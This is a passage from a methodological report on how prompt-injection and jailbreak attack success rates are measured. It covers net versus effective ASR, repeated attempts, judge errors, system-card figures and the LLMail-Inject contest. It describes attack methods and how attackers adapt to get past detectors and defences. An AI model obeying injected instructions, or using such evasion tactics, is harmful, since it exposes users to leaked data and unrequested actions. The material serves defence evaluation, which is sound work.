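The gap is much wider for Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions. Its net ASR was 2.1%, but 44 of the 48 attacks never reached it, and one of the remaining four succeeded. Its effective ASR was therefore 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 81%. Meta-SecAlign runs on a smaller Llama model instead of the DeepSeek model used for the baseline, and it earned 22.9% of the available marks on ordinary tasks, compared with 82.5% for the undefended agent. Its net ASR may be low mostly because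 the agent doesn't get far enough in its tasks to encounter an attack.

CaMeL writes a program for the user's task before it sees any outside text. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, none of the 45 attacks reached it, so its net ASR was 0% and its effective ASR was 0/0, which is undefined. It also completed none of the ordinary tasks. On AppWorld, none of the 20 attacks left after removing misses succeeded, but Wang and colleagues warn that the model may not have seen the malicious text even in those runs, because of how they connected CaMeL to the test.

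### Missing verdicts and common tasks

Both of METAPI's rates count runs that crashed or that the judge failed to score as unsuccessful attacks. This is a cautious way to avoid shrinking the denominator, but it means a defence can look more effective by breaking the agent. In the undefended Terminal-Bench results, 20 of the 45 attacks succeeded, a net ASR of 44.4%. Removing the 7 confirmed misses gives an effective ASR of 52.6%. Counting only the 30 attacks that received a usable verdict would raise the rate to 66.7%.

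Wang and colleagues also restrict their main comparison to a "common task subset", so that all the defences share one denominator. Judging by the rates, this kept 48 of 51 attacks for AppWorld, 85 of 87 for VitaBench (a customer-service test) and all 45 for Terminal-Bench. The paper doesn't state how the common tasks were chosen. If the rule were to keep only tasks that ran properly under every defence, one unreliable defence could change the results of all the others. The effect here is small because so few attacks are missing. Including the other three AppWorld attacks would move the undefended rate from 50.0% to somewhere between 47.1% and 52.9%.

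### When the defence changes the denominator

A more extreme example shows how far the net and effective reductions can diverge. Suppose testers plan 200 attacks. Without a defence, 20 never reach the model and 40 succeed. With the defence, 150 never reach the model and 10 succeed.

| | Planned | Reach the model | Succeed | Net ASR | Effective ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 200 | 180 | 40 | 20% | 22.2% |
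| Defended | 200 | 50 | 10 | 5% | 20% |
| RRR | | | | 75% | 10% |

The two reductions are linked, because net ASR is the share of attacks that reach the model multiplied by the effective ASR:

Undefended: 180/200 × 40/180 = 20%

Defended: 50/200 × 10/50 = 5%

The defence cut the share of attacks reaching the model from 90% to 25%. This 72% reduction accounts for most of the 75%.

The net figure measures how often the whole system comes to harm, and the effective figure measures how the model handles the attacks it reads. The 10% reduction in the effective rate could come entirely from a change in the mix of attacks rather than from greater resistance, because the 180 attacks behind the first rate and the 50 behind the second may be of different kinds. Suppose the 180 consist of 60 strong attacks that succeed half the time and 120 weak ones that succeed one time in twelve, giving 30 + 10 =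 40 successes. If the 50 attacks that reach the defended model are 14 strong and 36 weak, they would produce 7 + 3 = 10 successes with no change in resistance, which matches the observed number.

The same totals are also consistent with a large improvement. If all 50 attacks that reached the model were strong, the success rate of strong attacks would have fallen from 50% to 20%, a relative reduction of 60%. The effective rates can't distinguish these possibilities. Dropping cases is safer when the reason was fixed before the runs began, as when testers remove a faulty test case from both conditions. But whether an attack reaches the model depends on what the agent does, which the defence changes. The same objection applies to dropping invalid answers, refusals and crashes when the defence affects how often they happen.

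Testers can reduce the problem by comparing only attacks that reached the model in both conditions, but the result covers at most 50 of the 200 and leaves out the attacks that the defence steered the agent away from. Testers can also give both versions of the agent the malicious text at the same point, as InjecAgent does. METAPI has a replay mode that reruns the recorded steps up to the attack. Wang and colleagues didn't use it for their main results, because some defences plan or collect evidence from the first step and must do so in the run that tests them.

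The net reduction can also mislead if attackers can adapt. METAPI's attacks lie along the route that an undefended agent took, so a defended agent may avoid them just by taking a different route. An attacker who learned the new route could put the text there instead. If the defended model then encountered 180 of the 200 attacks, and 20% of those still succeeded, there would be 36 successes. The net ASR would be 18%, and the reduction would fall from 75% to 10%.

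## Re-analyses of published rates: attempts, goals and judges

Readers can calculate both net and effective ASR from METAPI's published counts, but many jailbreak papers publish much less. Chouldechova and colleagues found that authors often define ASR ambiguously and omit its calculation from their released code, so readers may be comparing percentages that measure different things.

They require that the quantities behind two ASRs be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence. Two ASRs don't meet this requirement if one allows a single try per goal and the other allows hundreds. They also require accurate measurement, or measurement validity, which is lacking if the judge makes too many mistakes, or makes different mistakes with and without the defence. Either problem can change a defence's RRR even when the defence stays the same.

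### The best of 392 responses against one

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an established method, GCG. They generated one response per request for GCG but 392 for their own method, eight at each of 49 model settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392, and the attack counted as a success if the judge accepted that response.

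With 392 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time will work at least once for 98% of requests, so the 89% and 31% don't show which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that also gives GCG 392 tries, using the intermediate versions of the attack that GCG produces.

They also reran part of the study with 49 responses per request at every setting. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make the model more vulnerable. In the rerun, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at nearly all settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose as the settings made the output more random. Randomness lowered the success rate for many requests but raised it for others from about zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

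A second experiment used requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues. That comparison gave each method about 50 tries per request but sent the same requests without a jailbreak, as a baseline, only once. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline success rate was 31% and the best method reached 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unchanged requests 50 times each, with highly random sampling, the success rate was 83%. Their judge wasn't identical to the original one, so the remaining five-point difference means little. But extra tries could explain most of the best method's apparent advantage, and the 83% rate was higher than that of most other methods, which had scored below 60%.

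In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) gave attacks and unchanged requests the same number of queries. With 80 queries per goal, unchanged requests succeeded on 98% of goals against Vicuna, more than any of the four automated attacks tested with that many queries (70% to 91%). Against Llama 2 7B, unchanged requests succeeded on only 9% of goals, while the four attacks succeeded on 34% to 81%. A one-try baseline would have hidden that the attacks added a lot on Llama 2 7B but nothing measurable on Vicuna.

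### From attempts to goals

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, K of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of reaching the goal at least once is therefore

Goal-level rate = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose a defence cuts p from 10% to 1%.

| Attempts per goal | Undefended | Defended | Absolute reduction | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
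| 1 | 10% | 1% | 9 points | 90% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 9.6% | 55.6 points | 85% |
| 25 | 92.8% | 22.2% | 70.6 points | 76% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63.4% | 36.6 points | 37% |
| 400 | almost 100% | 98.2% | 1.8 points | 2% |

The RRR falls with every extra attempt, while the absolute reduction rises and then falls. The number of attempts an attacker needs is a steadier measure. On average, the first success takes 10 attempts without the defence and 100 with it. Reaching any given goal-level rate takes about 10.5 times as many attempts with the defence as without it (log 0.90 / log 0.99). The extra attempts could stop a person typing requests by hand, but probably not someone running a script.

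The calculation assumes that attempts on a goal are independent and equally likely to succeed. An attacker who learns from failures breaks that assumption. Using a single average p for a whole test set also assumes every goal is equally hard, which is usually false. Luo and Han's results for unchanged requests show how much this matters.

| Target model | Average success per attempt | Goals reached in 80 attempts | Formula's prediction |
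|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 32.9% | 98% | almost 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.7% | 67% | almost 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.7% | 9% | 89% |

Vicuna and GPT-3.5 are about equally vulnerable to a single attempt. But GPT-3.5 gave no harmful answer to a third of the requests in 80 attempts, so the successful attempts must be concentrated on the others. Variation between goals always makes the goal-level rate lower than the formula's figure, because many of the extra attempts go to goals the attacker has already reached or has almost no chance of reaching. A developer therefore can't convert an attempt-level rate into a goal-level one without results for each goal.

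Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues first tested two attacks on Vicuna, allowing DeepInception one response per goal and an attack called rewriting five separate searches of up to five rounds each. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of goals and rewriting on 64%. They then allowed DeepInception five responses and cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The second test changed both the limit on responses and the number of searches, so the effect of each change is unknown. Rewriting also uses extra model calls to revise its prompts, so the two attacks used different amounts of computation even with an equal limit on responses.

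### Competing definitions of ASR

Luo and Han list three versions of ASR from earlier papers and add two of their own.

| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Average | Share of all attempts that succeed |
| Top-N | Share of goals reached in at least one of N attempts |
| Ensemble | Share of goals reached by at least one of several variants of an attack |
| Maximum-query | Share of goals reached by any variant on any attempt, within a fixed number of queries |
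| Once | Share of goals reached in a run that tries each variant once, averaged over runs |

A run can contain from one to 80 queries, so the "once" rate is not an attempt-level rate, though it looks like one. Against Vicuna, the attack MultiJail had a "once" rate of 98.8% with nine variants per run, and SeqBreak had 51.7% with three. With 36 queries each, both reached every goal.

Luo and Han use the maximum-query rate for their main results, which lets them compare attacks under the same query limit. For some defended systems they also report the "once" rate, so readers can calculate two RRRs for the same runs. Each attack below has only one variant, so "once" here means a single attempt.

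| Attack and target | Defence | Single attempt | RRR | All attempts | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Vicuna | Three prompt defences combined | 74.2% to 29.6% | 60% | 94% to 69% | 27% |
| Refusal, Vicuna | Examples of refusals in the prompt | 74.2% to 68.8% | 7% | 94% to 98% | −4% |
| Adaptive, GPT-3.5 | XGuard | 92.7% to 56.9% | 39% | 100% to 96% | 4% |
| Adaptive, Vicuna | XGuard | 83.3% to 35.7% | 57% | 100% to 46% | 54% |

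The Refusal attack had five attempts per goal and the Adaptive attack had 15. XGuard is a model that reads each exchange and blocks harmful answers. On GPT-3.5 it blocked many answers but let at least one through for nearly every goal, so its effect almost vanished over 15 attempts. On Vicuna it was more consistent. No attempt succeeded on 54 of the 100 goals, and the reduction was nearly the same by either rate. How well a defence holds up against repeated attempts depends on whether it fails on the same goals each time. (The change of sign in the second row comes from four goals and could be chance.)

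Luo and Han summarise a defence by averaging its RRRs over five attacks and two target models, giving each attack-model pair equal weight whatever its baseline. For the three prompt defences combined, this average is 27.6% with the maximum-query rates and 47.3% with the "once" rates.

### Success across configurations

Many attacks have settings, such as a choice of template, and a paper often reports only the result from the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting two more measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the gap between the best and mean ASR across tested settings, divided by the best ASR. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded.

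An attack called bijection learning was tested on Mistral-7B with 36 settings and 100 requests. The best setting succeeded on 81% of requests and the mean was 15.9%, so the Variant Sensitivity Measure was 0.80. Union Coverage was 100%. For another attack, PAIR, the best of three templates succeeded on 69% of requests, while at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. A developer who fixed only the requests that the best template exposed would have missed 19 of the 100.

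One objection is that the best result is the one to report, because a capable attacker would use the best setting. Maple and colleagues agree that the best result should be reported, but reply that an attacker can also try several settings, and different settings may work on different requests.

Union Coverage is a goal-level rate, so it rises with the number of tries as well as with their variety, a weakness the paper doesn't address. Three templates give an attacker three tries, and running the best template three times might also have reached 88%. The experiment lacks that baseline, which is the same kind that unchanged requests provided for the 17 jailbreak methods.

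The Variant Sensitivity Measure depends on which settings the testers include. Half of the 36 bijection settings used the three lowest values of one parameter, and 15 of those 18 never succeeded. Leaving out all 18 would raise the mean success rate from 15.9% to 28.1% and lower the measure from 0.80 to 0.65, without changing the best setting. The full list of settings and results, which Maple and colleagues ask authors to publish, is therefore more useful than the summary figure.

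### Errors by the judge

So far, this section has treated the judge's labels as correct. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it labels as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes. The rate that testers observe is

Observed ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Take a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02, and a defence that really prevents 90% of successes. If the defence cuts the true rate from 50% to 5%, the observed rates are

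Baseline: 0.9 × 50% + 0.02 × 50% = 46%

Defended: 0.9 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.4%

The apparent RRR is 86%. If the true rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the observed rate falls from 6.4% to 2.44%, and the apparent RRR is only 62%.

False positives cause all of this distortion. If the FPR were zero, each observed rate would be the true rate multiplied by the TPR, and the TPR would cancel in the RRR. A judge with no false positives could therefore miss half of the real successes and still give the right percentage reduction, provided it missed the same share with and without the defence. False positives don't cancel, and they make up a larger share of the observed rate as real successes become rarer. They account for 1 of the 46 percentage points in the first baseline, but 1.99 of the 2.44 in the last defended rate.

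An FPR of 2% may be optimistic. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. One of its two datasets had 330 responses, 73 of which people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The published scores are precise enough to work out how many mistakes three of the judges made. The table applies their error rates to the same 90% reduction.

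| Judge | TPR | FPR | Apparent RRR, 50% baseline | Apparent RRR, 5% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 2% | 86% | 62% |
| JADES | 92% | 3.9% | 83% | 48% |
| StrongReject | 89% | 5.8% | 79% | 37% |
| JailbreakBench | 75% | 11.7% | 66% | 19% |

JADES was the most accurate judge in the study, yet it would make a 90% reduction from a 5% baseline look like a 48% reduction. The dataset excludes outright refusals, which should be easy to label, so judges may do better in an ordinary test. But on Mu's other dataset, which includes refusals, JADES had a higher FPR of 5.8%. Some of these errors may be the human annotators' mistakes, since those who labelled the second dataset didn't always agree. Mu ran these three judges on the same underlying model, so the versions other researchers use may have different error rates.

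### When the errors differ between conditions

The calculations above assume that the judge has the same TPR and FPR with and without the defence. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which these rates differ between two systems. Each system has a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Its TPR is 76% and its FPR 16% on the first system, so the observed ASR is 46%. The rates are 90% and 30% on the second, so the observed ASR is 60%. If the second system were the undefended version of the first, a defence with no effect would appear to cut the ASR from 60% to 46%, a relative reduction of 23%.

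A defence could cause such a difference by changing the style or length of a model's answers, as TrustRAG did in the retrieval experiment. Luo and Han checked their judge against their own labels and found that it judged 82% of undefended outputs and 90% of defended ones correctly. They had deliberately included four experiments whose automatic labels looked doubtful, and the published percentages suggest that all four were in the undefended group. The gap therefore isn't clear evidence that the defences made outputs easier to judge.

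Errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% would wrongly report success on 39.5% of goals after 50 failed attempts at each, if its errors were independent. If each attempt succeeded 10% of the time without a defence and never with it, this judge would report success on nearly 100% of goals without the defence and 39.5% with it after 50 attempts per goal. A perfect defence would therefore appear to reduce the success rate by only about 60%. In practice, a judge probably repeats its mistakes on similar answers, so its errors would accumulate less.

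### One attack, ranked first and last

Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to compare eight attacks. The attack in languages with few speakers online ranked first under the search for refusal phrases, with an ASR of 96.0%, and first under a trained classifier, with 62.7%. It ranked last under a model judge that followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, with 2.7%.

The classifier was not always more lenient than the model judge. In 150 DeepInception cases, the classifier found no successes, while the model judge found 56. For the persuasion attack, the classifier found 10 and the model judge found 79, the most for any attack. No single adjustment for strictness could reconcile these results.

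The judges also didn't always assess the same responses. When an attack produced several responses to a goal, the phrase search counted a success if any of them lacked a refusal phrase. The classifier assessed only one response, chosen by a separate scoring model, while the model judge scored all of them and kept the highest score. The gaps between the judges' results therefore partly reflect how the responses were selected. The model judge may also have been biased, because the same model wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack.

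The choice of judge matters even without a jailbreak. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 once each, none of the three judges found a success. After 100 tries at each request, the phrase search counted 100% of them as successes, the classifier 80% and the model judge 50%. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated the figure at about 42%, using personal judgement instead of fixed criteria. Repeated requests probably produce some harmful answers that a single try would miss, but the study doesn't establish how many.

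### From an unsound comparison to a true rate

A re-analysis can show that a published comparison is unsound, often from the methods section alone. Generation Exploitation, for example, unfairly compares 392 tries of its own attack with one try of GCG. But finding this flaw doesn't show that GCG is the better attack, or how large the gap would be with equal tries. Chouldechova and colleagues had to generate new responses for their case study because the existing records weren't detailed enough.

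Disagreement between judges has the same limit. The judges may be using different definitions of success, or one definition with different errors, and the rates alone don't show which. Rearranging the judge-error formula seems to offer a way out:

True rate = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the attack that ranked first and last, the model judge's observed ASR was 2.7%. With the error rates from Mu's test of StrongReject, which uses the same scoring instructions, the formula gives a true rate of about −4%. A negative rate is impossible, so those error rates don't apply here; Mu used a different judge model and different responses. To estimate the true rate, Nguyen and colleagues would need people to label a random sample of the attack's own responses, using one agreed definition of success.

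## What developers and public contests report

A developer has every response its model gave in testing, so it can easily label a sample of the responses to a particular attack. Readers outside the company usually get only the final percentages. But developers can test the products people use, and contests can recruit hundreds of attackers who keep trying attacks until one succeeds.

### Three test sets for one browser agent

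In Anthropic's August 2025 browser pilot, the 52.5% reduction on the broad set is evidence about a fair range of the attacks known at the time, because its 123 cases came from 29 attack scenarios. The 100% reduction on the challenge set is good evidence that the fixes worked on the four attack types they were meant to stop, but weak evidence about any other type. Anthropic also did not report the number of runs on the challenge set. The smallest number that could give the 35.7% success rate measured before the fixes is 14, with 5 successes, and zero successes in 14 runs would rule out very little (the next section has the calculation).

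The 23.6% baseline is also ambiguous. The main text describes it as the rate without safety mitigations, but the chart's caption describes it as the rate with only the previous mitigations. If the caption is right, the 52.5% reduction is the effect of adding the new mitigations, and the effect of all the mitigations together is unknown.

All these tests used an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude acts mostly without asking. With the ordinary settings, Claude asks the user before it buys, publishes or shares personal data, so many attacks would succeed only if the user approved the action. The pilot gives no success rate for those settings. Willison (2025), a software developer, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". The 52.5% reduction does not answer his objection, which is about how often attacks still work.

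In November 2025, Anthropic tested four models against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. It published three rates for each model, so readers can choose the baseline.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards | RRR, old against none | RRR, improved against none | RRR, improved against old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 22.5% | 85.5% | 81.3% |
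| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 21.7% | 86.2% | 82.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 7.5% | 80.0% | 78.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 82.5% | 81.6% |

The choice of baseline hardly matters for the improved safeguards, because the old ones had so little effect. The old ones appear to be the safeguards from the August launch, which seemed to halve the success rate at the time but reduced successful attacks by only 5% to 22.5% three months later. The effect of the improved safeguards also shrank, from an 82.5% reduction for Opus 4.5 to about 5% on the attacks of 2026.

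The models, judges and settings changed along the way, so neither drop is a clean measurement. Still, the pattern is consistent with a developer building safeguards against the attacks it knows, then writing its next test from attacks that still work. Anthropic describes such a process, in which it adds each attack that beats a current model to a library and uses the library to train later models and safeguards. A large reduction at launch therefore partly measures how well the developer has dealt with earlier attacks.

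### Attempts and scenarios in one system card

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a long document on how they tested the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) is unusually informative about prompt injection. Over the same scenarios, with safeguards off and on, it gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success (a goal-level rate).

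Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, carried out the attacks in the coding and computer-use tests, making 200 attempts per scenario. Professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks, with 10 attempts per scenario. The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests were probes, which scan incoming content for injected instructions. The browser safeguard was "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table shows some of the results. All but the first are with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts.

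| Test and model | Attempts that succeeded, off to on | RRR | Scenarios with a success, off to on | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 (no extended thinking) | 17.44% to 4.11% | 76% | 38 to 26 of 40 | 32% |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% to 0.18% | 68% | 13 to 4 of 40 | 69% |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% to 0.41% | 9% | 8 to 11 of 40 | −38% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% to 5.11% | 28% | 7 to 8 of 14 | −14% |
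| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% to 0.08% | 99.7% | 81 to 1 of 129 | 98.8% |

For Opus 4.8 in computer use, the probes reduced successful attempts by more than a quarter, but the attacker succeeded in one more scenario. Working back from the total of 2,800 attempts gives 200 successes without probes, spread over seven scenarios, and 143 with them, spread over eight. A single lucky attempt is enough to add a scenario, so the increase is not evidence that the probes did harm. However, it suggests that they would have made little difference to an attacker with 200 tries.

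The relevant rate depends on the attacker. Someone who plants one message on a public web page for many agents to read will succeed at roughly the attempt-level rate. Someone who keeps trying to get into one company's system will come closer to the scenario-level rate, although Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection and that real attackers can seldom practise on the target.

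Opus 5's computer-use results depend almost entirely on which scenarios are in the test set. With extended thinking on, successful attacks fell from 15 (0.54% of attempts) to 7 (0.25%) when probes were added, an RRR of 53%. All of these successes came from one scenario. Without it, the baseline would have been zero and the RRR undefined. With extended thinking off, 11 attacks succeeded without probes and 12 with them, a difference that Anthropic treats as noise.

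Attack success rates for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied widely with the kind of software the agent used, according to figures that VentureBeat, a technology news site, took from the February 2026 system card. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. On a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so a change in one scenario would move either rate by about 7 points. The newer Opus 4.8 did far worse at coding in the July card, with up to 17.44% of attempts succeeding. Stronger attacks are a likelier explanation than a weaker model, and the two cards do not establish a trend.

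### Baselines that no user has

The browser test compares auto mode with a model that has no safeguards. But Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for the test, always runs at least the probes. Anthropic left out the probes-only configuration so that it could compare the bare model with its safest set-up. The 99.7% reduction for Opus 4.8 is accurate for that comparison, but a customer deciding whether to switch on auto mode would want to know how much it lowers the attack success rate compared with the probes alone. That reduction could be much smaller, and it can't be calculated from the table.

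Anthropic chose the 129 browser environments so that the model always sees the attack, which makes net and effective ASR the same in this test. In the results published with the Chrome release, by contrast, fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than the newer models. The system card's table does not show how often attacks would reach the model in ordinary use.

Product pages tend to omit the unit when they repeat figures from a system card. Anthropic's help page for Chrome users gives the success rate against Opus 4.8 as less than 0.08%, with no indication of whether this is per attempt or per scenario. The figure appears to come from the browser test, in which one of 1,290 attempts succeeded (0.078%). Counted by scenario, the same success is 1 in 129, or 0.8%, which is still low but ten times as high.

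### Two system cards and one supplier of attacks

Gray Swan also supplies a benchmark of indirect prompt injections to several developers. Gray Swan collects the attacks through public competitions, and the reported rate is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the Opus 5 card both include results from the benchmark. The table compares the tests in the two cards.

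| Model and test | Attack set | Unit and number of tries | Safeguards | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 40 scenarios | Attempts and scenarios, 200 tries | Off and on | Same model and scenarios |
| Opus 5, computer use | 14 scenarios | Attempts and scenarios, 200 tries | Off and on | Same model and scenarios |
| Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios | Attempts and scenarios, 10 tries | Off and on | Same model and scenarios |
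| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 1,130 attacks, 28 scenarios | Success within 1, 10 or 15 tries | Off | Other models, same attacks |
| Astra, OpenAI's own test | Automated attacks | Average per query | Not specified | Older model, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Astra, Gray Swan | 1,810 attacks | Success within 1, 10 or 15 tries | On | Older model, GPT-5.6 Sol |

Most of Anthropic's rows measure the effect of a safeguard, while OpenAI's rows compare two generations of model. In the Gray Swan row, the newer model has its safeguards on, so the reduction combines better training with any effect of the safeguards.

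On the 1,810 attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 tries was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, a relative risk reduction of 68.5%. Anthropic also tested Sol on its own set of 1,130 attacks and got 20.0%. Using that 20.0% as the baseline for Astra's 8.5% would wrongly give a reduction of 57.5%. The mistake would be easy to make, since both figures for Sol, the older model, come from Gray Swan's benchmark and allow 15 tries.

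Comparing Astra's 8.5% directly with Opus 5's 2.0% has the same problem. Attacks succeeded more often against Sol in OpenAI's set than in Anthropic's, which suggests that OpenAI's set is harder, though the two tests may also have run Sol differently. It is fairer to divide each model's rate by Sol's rate on the same set, which gives 10% for Opus 5 and 31% for Astra. This still assumes that the ratio between two models stays the same on easier and harder attacks. Astra was also tested with added safeguards, and Opus 5 without them.

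A third set of results, which includes Google's newest models, comes from a public tracker that Gray Swan runs and funds. iAfrica's news report *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* says that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's, but comparing Argon's 2.3% with the 2.0% in the Opus 5 card would put Anthropic ahead. Independent testing on one set of attacks is the best way to rank models, but the tracker doesn't compare results with and without a defence, so its figures can't show what any defence contributed.

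OpenAI's internal test gives a larger improvement than Gray Swan's. The company reports the share of attacks that failed, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, a gain of less than four points. ASR therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an RRR of 94%. The difference from Gray Swan's 68.5% may come partly from counting single queries instead of 15 tries, and partly from the choice of attacker, since a model should do best against the kind it was trained against. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, described in its *GPT-Red* (2026), and measured it with evaluations built on the same system.

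The two tests also rank the older models' safety in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists OpenAI's average attack success rates for the three GPT-5.6 models as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. In Anthropic's run of the Gray Swan benchmark, the rates within 15 tries were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

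### Attacks that beat an older model

Several of these comparisons use attacks selected or tuned on an older system. The clearest case is OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks. OpenAI generated the prompts by instructing attacker models to break its earlier models, and it says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and Sol are therefore to be expected. This is a mild form of testing only the attacks that worked. The old model's attack success rate is high partly because of how OpenAI chose the prompts, and a new model would look better even if it were equally vulnerable to attacks designed for it. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. This guards against a model that has merely learned the training attacker's habits, but it doesn't remove the new model's advantage over older ones.

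Anthropic also warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on the Gray Swan benchmark isn't directly comparable, because that model was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks. Anthropic's own coding test may have a similar bias. Anthropic refined Shade on an earlier set of models before running it on the latest ones, so some of the fall in attack success rate, from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, could reflect attacks that suit older models. The computer-use test had an almost identical fall, from 7.14% to 0.54%, and Anthropic says the attacker in that test was optimised directly on the test cases. If that means it was optimised against each model in turn, the similar fall suggests that the bias in the coding test is small.

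A contest in which people attack the newest model directly would be a better check. Anthropic has run such bug bounties for earlier models, but was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the card.

### A contest with 370,724 submissions

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that Microsoft researchers and colleagues ran, in which participants attacked a simulated email assistant. They wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. They knew in general terms how each defence worked, got feedback on every submission, faced no penalty for failures and competed for money. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams, about 1,270 per team.

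An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences missed it, and the assistant then called its email tool with the right address and content. The software recorded what the assistant tried to do even when a detector had caught the email, so the results separate getting past the defences from getting the assistant to make the call.

| Retrieved emails | Detected | Undetected |
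|---|---|---|
| All | about 183,000 | about 180,000 |
| Called the email tool | 34,000 | 7,200 |
| Called it with the right address and content | 21,400 | 3,000 |

The 3,000 full successes are 0.8% of all submissions. Another 21,400 would have succeeded if nobody had acted on the detectors' verdicts. Detection therefore cut successes in this fixed set of submissions from about 24,400 to 3,000, a reduction of 88%. Detection after the fact can't turn a failed submission into a successful one, so this is a matched comparison in which every submission's outcome is known both with and without detection.

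Without detectors, participants would probably have succeeded more than 24,400 times, because they could have written blunter emails. Only 4% of the emails that got past the detectors made the assistant call its tool, compared with about 19% of the detected ones. The 88% therefore probably understates the detectors' effect, because it leaves out the attacks that participants weakened to avoid detection.

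### Counting teams instead of submissions

The contest had 40 levels in its first phase, one for each combination of four retrieval set-ups, two target models and five defences (four single defences and all of them together). Abdelnabi and colleagues chose not to compare the levels' difficulty by the share of submissions that succeeded, because teams usually developed an attack on one level, failing many times, and then took the finished version to others. Suppose ten teams each fail 99 times on level A before succeeding, then reuse the working email on level B and succeed on the second try. Even if the levels are equally hard, the ASR is 1% on A and 50% on B because the teams started with A.

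They used the team success rate (TSR) instead:

TSR = teams that solved the level / teams that attempted it

In the example, the TSR is 100% for both levels. The table gives the real TSRs for the task where the attacker had to make the assistant find a figure in another email and leak it, with GPT-4o-mini as the target. The last column gives the average number of submissions that successful teams made before their first success, across all four retrieval set-ups.

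| Defence | Team success rate | Submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting (marks off untrusted text) | 52.9% | not reported |
| TaskTracker (reads the model's internal activity) | 44.0% | 159 |
| Model judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All combined | 16.6% | not reported |

Submission counts measure effort, which TSR does not, since a team that needs five tries and a team that needs 5,000 count the same in TSR. But the counts are biased because they leave out teams that never succeeded. About two-thirds of teams failed against the model judge on this task, so the effort required is probably well above the average of 506 submissions. The standard deviation for the judge was 948, nearly twice the average, so a few very persistent teams had a large influence on the average.

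TSR also depends on which teams choose to attempt a level. If only the strongest teams attempt the hardest levels, those levels will look easier than they are. Abdelnabi and colleagues checked this by counting only teams that had solved several levels, and the ranking of the defences stayed much the same. The combined defences' TSR of 16.6% is 72% below the classifier's 60.0%, but all 40 levels had a defence, so there is no undefended rate from which to measure either one's reduction.

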